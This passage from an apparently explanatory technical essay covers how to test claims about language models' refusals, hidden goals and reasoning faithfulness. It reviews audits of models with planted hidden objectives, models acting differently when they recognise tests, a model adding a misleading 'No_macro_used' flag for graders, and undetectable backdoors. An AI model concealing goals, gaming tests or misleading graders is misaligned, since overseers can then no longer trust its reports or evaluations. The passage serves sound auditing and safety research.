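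The remedy is to take two requests that are equally harmful but differ in wording, persona, language or access to tools, and swap everything in one layer except harmfulness between them, as the last section's version of the claim requires. Because the requests are equally harmful, it doesn't matter if some information about harm lies outside the variable that distributed alignment search has located. If the claim is true, the model should refuse or answer as it did before the swap. A change from one to the other would suggest that refusal also depends on something else that differs between the requests, unless the swap has produced activations that no real request would.

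OLMo-3 would be a poor choice for this experiment because it already grants so many harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B would be better, since it refused nine out of ten harmful requests in Reblitz-Richardson's baseline test. The sample would also have to be larger. Even if 42 independent swaps all matched the prediction, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the agreement rate is at least about 93%. Raising that bound to 99% would take 299 swaps without a failure for each combination of wording, persona, language and tools the claim is meant to cover.

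## "No hidden goal influences the outputs"

The refusal claim at least specifies which variable to look for, but to test "No hidden goal influences the outputs", a tester first has to decide what a goal would look like inside a network.

Suppose the hospital's assistant now recommends one of two drugs, A or B, for each patient. Published guidelines list the suitable drug for each diagnosis. The hospital worries that the assistant has a hidden goal of raising sales of drug A.

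### What would count as a goal

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that blocks a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and ice sends the mouse the wrong way a quarter of the time. Going right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), so the mouse goes right. If the cheese is usually on the left instead, and the mouse learns this, it goes left.

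The mouse would also change direction if the ice usually reversed its movements. But it would stop responding to changes in the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, so its position isn't a goal. A variable counts as a goal only if the policy still responds to changes in how it behaves after the experimenter cuts off all of the variable's effects.

A tester could change the consequences of the assistant's recommendations. For example, the tester could state in the prompt that pharmacies now fill every prescription for A with B, then check whether the assistant starts recommending B to patients who need A.

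However, by this definition a trained network is generally not an agent, because its policy no longer adapts. The training process is an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. A language model can still be tested, because it can respond to news in its prompt. But the hospital would also want to know if training has given the assistant a habit of recommending A whatever it reads.

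*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines an agent as intending an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good for the agent. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he wouldn't have started the fire if he were going to get it anyway. But he would still have started it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

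The hospital's tester could tell the assistant that a fixed contract already guarantees sales of drug A. If the assistant's recommendations then move back towards the guidelines, its earlier recommendations were partly meant to raise sales.

Ward and colleagues tried this kind of test on GPT-4. When instructed to make the user say "banana", the model hinted at the fruit, kept hinting when the user said "apple", and stopped when the user said "banana". In a less clear case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The definition, read literally, implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. The added sentence may instead have revealed what the instructions were for, or made the model weigh harmlessness more heavily. A tester could avoid this problem by changing a predicted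 outcome inside the network instead of changing the prompt, but would first have to find the prediction.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better than chance a goal predicts behaviour. They represent the goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a value. They then consider policies that pursue it with different degrees of success but are otherwise as random as possible. If the system chooses an action d from n options, its score is

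MEG = the maximum over these policies π of E[log π(d | what the system observes) − log(1/n)].

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy gives the mouse's choices an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69.

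When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over a whole class of utility functions. A search through a large class can miss the highest-scoring function, so the result is only a lower bound. It can provide evidence of a goal but can't rule one out.

The score also depends on which variables the tester includes. Without restrictions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text wouldn't be very informative. But if the tester forgets to include sales, a strong drive to raise them may not show up.

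| Definition | What to look for in the assistant | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | A link from what the assistant has learned about the effects of its recommendations to the rule it uses to choose them | A fixed habit of recommending A |
| Ward and colleagues | A predicted outcome, such as sales of A, whose guarantee would change the recommendation | An outcome that the tester doesn't think to guarantee |
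| MacDermott and colleagues | A utility function that predicts the recommendations better than chance | A goal about something the tester didn't measure, or one that acts only on other inputs |

These are mainly tests of behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues leave applying their measure to a network's hidden states to future work. But under the second and third definitions, a high-level model with a hidden goal needs a prediction of how each recommendation would affect sales and an arrow from that prediction to the choice, not just a variable labelled "goal".

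### Three readings of the sentence

"No hidden goal influences the outputs" could mean any of the following:

1. The network contains no variable that encodes such a goal.
2. The network may contain one, but it has no effect on the outputs.
3. On stated inputs, the effect of any such variable is below a stated limit.

On the first reading, every high-level model with a goal variable fails under every permitted map. This isn't an abstraction claim, because it doesn't propose a high-level model. If the maps are unrestricted, the theorem of Sutter and colleagues implies that the claim is false whenever some model with a hidden goal gives the same outputs as the network. If the maps must be linear, the tester would have to try every possible goal.

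The claim that a model does not represent the goal of selling more of a drug is also likely to be false of any capable language model, for harmless reasons. For example, a model has to represent that goal to write a novel about a corrupt pharmacist. The hospital needs to know whether the representation affects the model's recommendations.

The second reading is an ordinary abstraction claim if the tester can name the goal variable, G. The high-level model contains G but has no arrow from G to the recommendation, so interchanging G should not change the recommendation. For an unknown goal, the tester would have to repeat this test for every candidate, including goals nobody has thought of and goals that the network stores in several redundant copies.

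The third reading limits the claim to particular inputs and allows a small effect, which makes the claim testable without naming any goal.

### Replacing the search with a goal-free model

The tester can specify a high-level model that contains no goal, rather than look for one, and check that this model accounts for the recommendations while everything else varies. For the assistant, the model looks up the drug that the guideline lists for the patient's diagnosis and recommends it.

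As in the refusal claim, R(h, u) is the network's response when the tester sets the two parts of a layer to h and u. Here, for a prompt x, h(x) is the activations that carry the guideline's drug, u(x) is the rest of the layer, and H(x) is the recommendation that the goal-free model predicts. The substitute claim is that, for prompts x and y drawn independently from the stated inputs,

Pr[R(h(x), u(y)) ≠ H(x)] ≤ ε.

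Drawing u from another prompt also resamples any goal that lies in the rest of the layer. Resampling can't remove a goal that is equally active on every prompt or one that shares activations with the guideline's drug, but the comparison with H can still expose either kind by showing recommendations that depart from the guidelines.

This test can find a goal that has no visible effect on the test prompts. Suppose the assistant recommends A whenever a prompt mentions the hospital's budget. Half of the test prompts are about patients who should get A. The budget comes up in 10% of the test prompts, all of them in that half, so the assistant follows the guidelines on every ordinary run. When the tester resamples the rest of the layer, its values come from a budget prompt 10% of the time, and in half of those cases the patient should get B. The assistant therefore wrongly recommends A in 5% of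 the tests, and the claim fails if ε is 1%.

#### A goal with a missing trigger

Now suppose the assistant promotes A only when the prompt contains a certain purchasing code, and no test prompt contains it. Resampling can't reveal the goal, because the goal isn't active in any test run and so can't be copied into another. The assistant matches the goal-free model in every test. The claim is true, since the goal has no effect on the outputs for the stated inputs, but the assistant still has a hidden goal.

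Drawing more prompts from the same distribution won't reveal it. Even if the code appeared in one prompt in 100,000, finding a failure could easily take hundreds of thousands of tests.

A tester could try to trigger the goal directly by setting the activations to values that no test prompt produces. But the tester would have to find the right values, and a strange response might only mean that the intervention had put the network in an unnatural state. Even a thorough search might fail. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no practical test can detect.

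The substitute claim is also limited because someone has to write the goal-free model. This is feasible for a choice between two drugs, but not for everything a general assistant might write. Developers therefore also search for hidden goals directly, and researchers have tried to measure how well these searches work.

### Audits of models with planted goals

One way to test a search for hidden goals is to train a goal into a model and ask auditors who don't know the goal to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model's goal was to get high scores from reward models, which rate responses during training.

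*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the audited version of this model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. It was first trained on texts about an invented Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as liking recipes with chocolate, but others were harmful, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal this. Marks and colleagues reported that their model also acted on preferences that training had never rewarded, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

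Four teams audited the original model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found its hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and didn't find it.

This suggests that access matters a lot, although four teams are too few to give a success rate. Access to the training data was especially helpful here because the data contained the documents about the invented paper. Anthropic has since released an open-source replication, and attempts to expose its goal through prompts alone also failed. The researchers found a feature related to the goal inside the network, but they did not run an auditing game, so they were unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditor.

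In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues had also looked inside a model with this goal. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Lindsey's team found a feature for reward-model bias just before the model's midpoint and often saw such features at the marker that opens the assistant's reply. The team didn't find them in later layers, so an auditor who searched only those layers could have wrongly concluded that the model had no such feature.

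#### Turning activations into text

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) describes a model's activations in ordinary English. It consists of two language models, both built from the model under study, and works as follows:

1. Take the activations at one token in one layer.
2. The first model, the verbalizer, receives these activations in place of a word and writes a short description.
3. The second model, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to predict the original activations.
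4. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that allow accurate predictions, and adjusts the reconstructor to predict better.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure accuracy as the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always predicting the average activations and 1 if it is perfect. Their NLAs scored 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions leave out 20% to 40% of the variance, and the missing part could include a goal.

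Training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truth, and the descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could check these patterns only for claims about the text, not for claims about what the model was thinking.

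They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 audit the model with the planted goal, using different sets of tools. With an NLA, Claude could find the root cause without seeing any training data. In a typical successful audit, it asked the model for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and read descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into a long list of labelled features, didn't reliably help.

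The depth of the NLA mattered too. One trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models, while one trained two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but never reward models. NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of biased behaviours the auditor found. They mainly helped it connect behaviours it had already seen to their common cause.

An audit counted as successful if the auditor showed in the report that the model had knowledge of these biases as a documented phenomenon, even without showing that this knowledge *caused* the biased responses. The auditor's success is therefore stronger evidence that the network represents the goal than that the goal affects the outputs. The hospital's claim denies the effect on the outputs.

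An NLA can provide causal evidence if a tester edits its description. The reconstructor turns the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and the tester adds the difference between the two sets of activations to the model's activations. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 saw a formula that rewarded even numbers, followed by a request for an odd one. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description at one token increased the share of odd answers more than adding a random vector did.

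This shows that the located activations affect the answer. However, the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers apparently couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

#### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Results for one planted goal may not apply to others. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. They trained four copies of Llama 3.3 70B for each behaviour, one for each combination of two ways of teaching it and two ways of training the model not to confess.

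The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and had at most one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool. Some of the overall results were:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
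| Summaries from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Many varied openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Many varied prompts for the model to write the *user's* next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue, with no chat format | 58.0% |

The three best tools use another language model to write the openings, prompts or texts, and none of them examines the network's internals. Tools that do examine the internals helped mainly with the easiest group of models, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. A tool could produce useful evidence without helping the agent, because the agent might use the tool too little, fail to separate the evidence from noise, or fail to turn the evidence into a correct guess.

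An auditor's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. When a model had learned it from documents describing it, the best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time, even after the stronger training against confession. When a model had learned it from example conversations, the improvement over plain chat was modest and largely disappeared with the stronger training. If a goal arose by accident, nobody would know how it got into the model.

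Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so the results also don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that has none. In a real audit, somebody would have to check all ten guesses.

### When the trigger is not being tested

The purchasing code was absent from the test prompts by chance, but a trigger such as "this is not a test" would be absent whenever the model recognised the tests. Every resampled activation would then come from a run in which a goal with that trigger was inactive, even though ordinary use would activate the goal all the time.

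Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for unspoken awareness of being tested in Opus 4.6. For each conversation, they generated descriptions at 50 random tokens of the model's responses and counted the conversation as showing awareness if any description referred to a test. By this measure, more than 5% of conversations showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model's output never mentioned suspecting a test. For comparison, the method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations.

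These percentages are hard to interpret because the method has 50 chances to flag each conversation. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of descriptions, it would wrongly flag about 5% of conversations. It can also miss the model's awareness of being tested. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model said it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected that suspicion. The researchers therefore recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

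Measured awareness of being tested was higher on evaluations than in ordinary use. Steering the model's activations towards "this is a test" raised it, and steering them away lowered it. Rewriting test prompts to sound more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged, although several of the differences were within the noise.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that none of these checks isolates a belief that the model is being tested, because a variable for artificial-sounding prompts or for the format of benchmark questions would change in the same way. The steering comparison is probably the best of the three, because its vector came from prompts that differed in whether they announced a test, but even that vector might represent artificiality in general.

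*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) finds a similar gap. In all 320 comparisons, NLA descriptions were enough to tell the true account of a conversation from a false one. But the false accounts came from different conversations, so they were easy to rule out. The experiment didn't test claims about the model's own processing, which are the claims an auditor looking for hidden goals needs most.

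*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces tests closer to an auditor's work. One checks whether an NLA can reveal something the model recognises but can't report, and another checks whether it can show that a misleading hint caused an error. The paper also modifies NLAs to combine activations from several layers and tokens, which could reduce the risk of looking in the wrong layer.

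The variable can affect safety results, whatever the right name for it is. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that suppressing internal representations related to being tested increased the model's misaligned behaviour in some evaluations. If the suppression changed nothing else, the original scores were too favourable because the model had recognised the tests. But suppression can have side effects, so we can't infer from the size of the change exactly how the model would behave in ordinary use.

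A claim about hidden goals should therefore include a variable T for whether the model takes the situation to be a test, and state that the outputs don't depend on T. This specifies what the tester has to change, which "no hidden goal" doesn't. An original scenario and its realistic rewrite are a natural base and source pair, since the task is the same in both. The tester can interchange T between them and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

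The prompts should vary format and belief separately, so that the effect of format isn't mistaken for the effect of belief. Some could be exam-style questions that real students pasted into a chat, and others could be casual requests with a note saying they are part of a test. These prompts wouldn't reveal a goal with a different trigger, such as the purchasing code, but they would cover a trigger that ordinary test prompts are likely to miss every time.

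### From planted goals to unplanted ones

Finding a planted goal shows that a method can detect a goal of that kind in that model. How much a failed search shows about an unplanted goal depends on how often the method would find one. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has an unplanted goal, and an audit that never raises false alarms finds nothing. If the audit finds 58% of hidden goals, the best overall rate in AuditBench, the probability falls to 0.042/0.942, or about 4.5%. If it would find only 10% of unplanted goals, the probability falls to 9.1%.

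We don't know which figure is closer to the truth. Repeating the audit may help less than it seems to, because similar searches are likely to miss the same goal.

Planted goals may be easier to find than goals that arise in ordinary training. The researchers who plant a goal can describe it in a sentence, so a grader can recognise it in an auditor's report. An unplanted goal might have no such description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that some information in a network may be impossible to put into words, and suggest that a model with a backdoor, for example, might be unable to describe its trigger. The NLA in their auditing experiment also started as a copy of the model with the planted goal, so it already contained some information about the invented paper. Auditors of a real model can start from a copy too, but that helps only if the model has learned information about its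 goal that it can express in words.

Audits have also found behavior that nobody planted. In one task, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro despite instructions not to, and added a variable called "No_macro_used", set to "True". In the NLA's descriptions, this was an attempt to mislead whoever was grading the work, although the model's output contained no such reasoning. This is closer to an undisclosed goal than any of the toy examples, but the evidence for the motive comes from the NLA's descriptions, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report no intervention on a variable representing that motive.

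The researchers had stronger confirmation in the case of an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as probably a native speaker of that language. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. The auditors knew where to look because the model had already produced a strange answer, and they would have no such clue about a goal whose trigger never appears during testing.

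## "The stated reasoning is the causal route to the answer"

If a model reasoned in text that people could read, developers would have less need to search its network for hidden goals. But the text would help little if the model had already computed its answer and the reasoning had no effect on it, like D1 in the second equality circuit.

### The claim as a causal model

Let Q be the question (meaning everything in the prompt), C the stated reasoning and A the answer. The high-level model is

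Q → C → A,

with no arrow from Q to A. The reasoning is a *mediator*, a variable through which one variable affects another. Researchers often call reasoning that plays this role *faithful*. *CASE* (2026), which proposes a way to train models to rely on their reasoning, requires that the instruction influence the answer only through the reasoning. *FACT-E* (2026) uses the same causal model to estimate how far people can trust a piece of reasoning.

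Suppose a tester can set the prompt to q and the reasoning to c, and let A(q, c) be the answer that the model then gives. The claim has two parts:

- A(q, c) is the answer that c supports.
- A(q, c) = A(q′, c) for every c and every q and q′.

Taken literally, the equation is too strict, because it lets the prompt influence the answer only through the stated reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "so the second option is right", the model has to look back at the question to see what the second option is. It may also have to follow an instruction in the prompt to answer in French. A usable version lists these permitted influences and lets q and q′ differ only in other respects.

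People who read the reasoning rely on its meaning, not its exact words. Suppose the hospital's assistant writes "therefore" when it is about to promote drug A and "so" when it isn't. All of the question's influence could then pass through the text, but no reader would notice the code. The claim therefore needs the meaning of the reasoning as a variable, M, in the chain Q → M → A. The alignment map assigns a meaning to each text, and rewording must leave the answer alone:

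A(q, c) = A(q, c′) whenever c and c′ mean the same thing.

Someone has to judge which rewordings preserve the meaning. Replacing "may" with "will", for example, could change a medical recommendation for a good reason.

*CASE* points out that the model answers using the activations at the reasoning's tokens, which it computed with the question in its context. These activations can carry information from the question that the words leave out. The question therefore has two routes to the answer outside the written reasoning, and blocking one leaves the other open. The model can look back at the question while answering, or it can use what it stored about the question while writing the reasoning.

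### An assistant that uses its reasoning and something else

Suppose the dosage assistant now writes a line of reasoning before each dose, such as "The patient is in the heavy band." It gives the dose for whichever band it wrote, but doubles that dose if the prompt says the patient is paying privately, which the reasoning never mentions.

Anna weighs 15 kg and isn't paying privately. Robert weighs 50 kg and is. Combining each prompt with each line of reasoning gives four doses:

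| Prompt | Reasoning | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's | Anna's ("light") | 100 mg |
| Anna's | Robert's ("heavy") | 400 mg |
| Robert's | Anna's ("light") | 200 mg |
| Robert's | Robert's ("heavy") | 800 mg |

Replacing Anna's prompt with Robert's, and letting the assistant write new reasoning, raises the dose by 700 mg. This is the *total effect*. To separate the routes, let C(q) be the reasoning that the model writes for prompt q, where q is Anna's prompt and q′ is Robert's. The *mediated effect* comes from changing only the reasoning, and the *direct effect* from changing only the prompt:

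- mediated effect = A(q, C(q′)) − A(q, C(q)) = 400 − 100 = 300 mg
- direct effect = A(q′, C(q)) − A(q, C(q)) = 200 − 100 = 100 mg

If the claim is true, the direct effect is zero for every pair of prompts. In this example, the direct and mediated effects add up to 400 mg, but the total effect is 700 mg, because doubling adds more to a larger dose. A tester therefore has to measure the direct effect instead of subtracting the mediated effect from the total.

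When answers aren't numbers, testers can count how often the answer changes. Suppose 10% of the hospital's test prompts mention private payment, regardless of the patient's weight:

| Intervention | Share of runs in which the dose changes |
|---|---|
| Keep the prompt, replace the reasoning with a line for another band | 100% |
| Keep the reasoning, use another random patient's prompt | 18% |
| Keep the reasoning, change only whether the prompt mentions private payment | 100% |
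| Keep the prompt, reword the reasoning | 0% |

A tester who only edited the reasoning would find that the dose changed every time, which is the strongest evidence a flip rate can give that the assistant uses its reasoning. But payment also changes the dose every time, so the fact that the assistant uses the steps doesn't imply that they are the only route to the dose.

A stricter tester might check whether each edit produces the exact dose for the new band. The score would then be 90%, since the assistant doubles the dose in the other 10% of runs. But if no test prompt mentioned private payment, this score would also be 100%.

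### What each intervention tests

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts and found that models followed them without mentioning them in their reasoning. The same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut the models' reasoning short or put errors into it and checked whether the answer changed. These results concern much older models, but testers still use both approaches.

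| Intervention | Part of the claim it tests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a step in the text | The answer follows the reasoning | The model may notice the edit and correct it |
| Swap the activations at a stated step | The answer uses what those activations carry | The original word remains in the text and in earlier layers |
| Change the question, keep the reasoning | There is no direct arrow from question to answer | The question and the reasoning may no longer fit together |
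| Reword the reasoning | Only the meaning matters | The rewording may change the meaning |

Turpin and colleagues' approach changes the question but lets the model write new reasoning. It can show that a hint changed the answer and that the reasoning didn't mention the hint, but not whether the hint affected the answer through the reasoning or bypassed it. For example, if the hint is a professor's guess, the model might write a one-sided argument for the professor's option without mentioning the professor, and then follow that argument. In that case, the hint's effect would pass entirely through the reasoning.

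*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) estimates the direct and mediated effects for several kinds of hint. With a professor's hint, the mediated effect was clearly nonzero for Llama-3.3-70B on both sets of questions, and for Qwen-3-32B on the one set with enough data. In several cases it was larger than the direct effect. The direct effect was usually larger for hints in the prompt's metadata, while the mediated effect was generally larger for hints given by black squares. Qwen's mediated effect was negative for the metadata hint, so its reasoning apparently made the hinted answer less likely.

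These results count against the claim wherever the direct effect isn't zero. They also show that the claim doesn't rule out unstated influences on the reasoning. For example, a hidden goal could slant the argument even if the answer came entirely from the reasoning (Q → C → A).

#### Three requirements that can come apart

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, split faithfulness into three requirements:

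- *Sufficiency:* the reasoning leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so the entropy H(A | C) is low.
- *Completeness:* once we know the reasoning, the question tells us almost nothing more about the answer, so the conditional mutual information I(Q; A | C) is close to zero.
- *Necessity:* changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Completeness is the closest of these to the missing arrow, but it concerns information rather than intervention. If all heavy patients and no others paid privately, an observer could infer how a patient paid from whether the word "heavy" appeared. The dosage assistant would then be complete on that data, even though payment would still double its doses. An assistant that always answered "200 mg" would also be complete.

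Jia and colleagues tested several measures of faithfulness on Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, using difficult science questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. According to four judge models, Qwen's reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek's in 54.3%. A good measure should therefore rate Qwen as more faithful.

The entropy measure did, and so did two measures of how sensitive the answer is to small changes at each token. But a necessity measure that hides the reasoning from the answer tokens gave the opposite result, because hiding it changed Qwen's answers less. This could happen if Qwen was better at recovering the answer from the question when the reasoning was hidden, whichever route it normally used. Acknowledging a hint is also an imperfect standard for the causal claim, since a model could mention a hint and still take the answer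 directly from the prompt.

### How often the answer follows a stated step

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, applied interchange interventions to steps that two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B, had written themselves. A step is "load-bearing" if its content carries through to the answer.

The task was to follow a chain of facts about invented names, which the model couldn't have memorised. A two-step item might include these facts:

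- The mentor of Dorp is Velk.
- The neighbour of Velk is Sarn.
- The neighbour of Quib is Tolm.

The question asks for the neighbour of Dorp's mentor. The model should write "Velk" as step 1, "Sarn" as step 2 and "Sarn" as the answer. The real items had two to six steps, with 50 items of each length, and included some irrelevant facts.

For each step, the researchers also wrote a version of the prompt with one fact changed. In the example, Dorp's mentor could become Quib. The original prompt already contains the fact needed to continue from Quib, so a model that uses the swapped step should answer "Tolm". Each test then went as follows:

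1. Run the changed prompt and find the tokens where the model writes "Quib" as step 1.
2. Save the activations at those tokens in one layer.
3. Run the original prompt up to the end of step 1, replacing the activations for "Velk" with those for "Quib". The visible text still contains "Velk".
4. Let the model write the rest and see whether it answers "Tolm".

Requiring the model to produce the predicted name is a stricter criterion than a drop in accuracy, because a swap that merely confused the model would rarely produce that name. The experiment includes only runs in which the model had originally followed the format and answered correctly.

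| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Usable runs out of 250 | 224 | 120 |
| Predicted answer after an activation swap | 76.9% | 54.8% |
| Predicted answer after a text edit | 88.2% | 67.6% |
| Activation swaps, two-step items | 75–79% at every length | 68.4% |
| Activation swaps, six-step items | 75–79% at every length | 29.7% |

The main result for Qwen3-4B comes from 851 interventions at layer 8 of 36. The figure was 78.3% at layer 4, and the effect had disappeared by layer 20, apparently because the later tokens already contained the relevant information from the stated step.

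The controls mostly support this interpretation:

- Putting the same activations at a random position outside the steps produced the predicted answer 11.3% of the time.
- Swapping activations after the model had given its answer never changed it.
- Swapping in a name from a different item, which the current prompt didn't contain, made the model answer with that name in 1% to 15% of cases.
- Swapping the activations of the underlying fact in the prompt, and letting the model write all of its reasoning again, produced the predicted answer 83% of the time.

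Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane treat 83% as the most the method could achieve and write that stated steps reach about 96% of it, but 76.9 is about 93% of 83.

#### Does text editing exaggerate?

For the text edits, the researchers replaced the name in the written step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. On matched cases, this gave the predicted answer 11.4 percentage points more often than the activation swap did. Only the text edit produced the predicted answer in 111 cases, and only the swap did in 14. The gap was largest on the easiest items, at 20.2 points for two-step items compared with 6.6 for six-step items. The researchers conclude that text editing overstates how much answers depend on stated reasoning.

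That conclusion depends on which variable the claim is about. If the variable is the text, editing the text is the more direct test. The swap at layer 8 may understate the dependence because it leaves the original name in the earlier layers, where later tokens can still read it. The text edit's 88.2% is higher than the supposed ceiling of 83%, which suggests that some of the gap comes from failed swaps.

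Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane acknowledge that the model receives different input under the two interventions, and that swaps in early layers partly amount to replacing the word. When two names had different numbers of tokens, the swap covered only part of the longer one. They tested only one family of small models on one kind of artificial problem, and always generated text by choosing the most likely next token.

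The published margin of error for the 76.9% is 2.8 points, which is what the usual formula gives for 851 independent tests. But the tests come from at most 224 runs, so they aren't fully independent. If all the tests within a run always agreed, the margin would be about 5.5 points.

For the weaker model, Qwen3-1.7B, the share of swaps that produced the predicted answer fell to less than a third on six-step items, although its written steps were correct in every run the researchers used. A safety claim about one model's reasoning may therefore fail for a smaller model from the same family.

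These tests show that Qwen3-4B usually continues from the step it has written instead of working that step out again from the facts. They don't establish that the stated steps are the *only* route to the answer. To look for a direct arrow from the facts to the answer, a tester could let the model write all of its steps, change the facts in the prompt, run the model over the same steps again and ask for the answer. If the steps are the only route, the answer should still match them.

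### When the model corrects the edit

Edits to the reasoning are harder to interpret when the model can already answer the question correctly. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) reversed the logic of the first step in a GPT-4o agent's reasoning, and the agent then rewrote all the later steps. Another model scored how similar the new final answer was to the original, and a nearly unchanged answer counted as a violation. The violation rate was 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics.

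In one run, the edit made the agent start from the premise that humans aren't causing climate change, but its final answer barely changed. Khanzadeh takes such cases as evidence that the reasoning is theatre. But the paper also reports that the agent's later steps often identified the contradiction and returned to its original position. If those corrected steps led to the answer, the answer came from the reasoning, just as someone who fixes an early mistake in a calculation still relies on the calculation.

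The figures are also hard to trust. The paper describes a dataset of 500 queries but reports an audit of 30 reasoning traces, with an overall violation rate of 76.7%. No division of 30 traces into three groups could produce rates of 92%, 96% and 20%, so these rates must come from a larger set that the paper doesn't explain.

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, try to allow for corrections. Their benchmark has 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code, law and paper reviews. Each comes with a piece of subtly flawed reasoning that leads to a particular wrong answer. The researchers placed this text at the start of the model's own reasoning and let the model continue. They counted a model as faithful on a problem if two conditions held:

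- The reasoning and the answer took the same position, both with and without the flawed text, unless the model openly explained why it had changed its mind.
- The flawed text changed the position that the model took in its later reasoning or in its answer.

Across 12 open models, 49.7% of outputs failed. Most failures came from inconsistency, such as reasoning that favours one option followed by an answer that gives another, so the figure doesn't mean that half of the answers bypassed the reasoning. We would want a careful model to spot the planted flaw, explain it and return to its original answer, but as the definition is written, a model that does this also fails because its position hasn't changed.

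Mathematics and code were among the worst areas in this benchmark, while Khanzadeh found that answers depended on the reasoning most in mathematics. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the benchmark counts mismatches between reasoning and answer, while Khanzadeh counts answers that stay the same after an edit. Han and colleagues also found that accuracy was only weakly related to faithfulness once they controlled for the model and the task. Adding reinforcement learning to a model that had already learned from examples could reduce faithfulness even when accuracy didn't drop.

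### Steps that stop mattering, or matter in the wrong direction

A claim about "the reasoning" may be true of some steps and false of others. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted one step at a time, deleted everything after it and measured the model's margin, meaning how strongly it preferred the right answer to the best wrong one. Their score is the percentage of the margin that the corruption removes:

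score = 100 × (original margin − margin after corruption) / |original margin|.

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the score is 75. The experiment tested three models of 6.7 to 9 billion parameters on bracket matching, logical deduction and school arithmetic, with 100 problems per task. It also included reworded steps with the same meaning, to check that any effect came from the content.

The score typically peaked 70% to 85% of the way through the reasoning, and later steps had little or negative effect. Those steps may only repeat or format a result the model has already reached, so this pattern needn't worry someone who monitors the reasoning. The method can't fully separate the effect of a wrong step from the effect of losing the steps that follow it.

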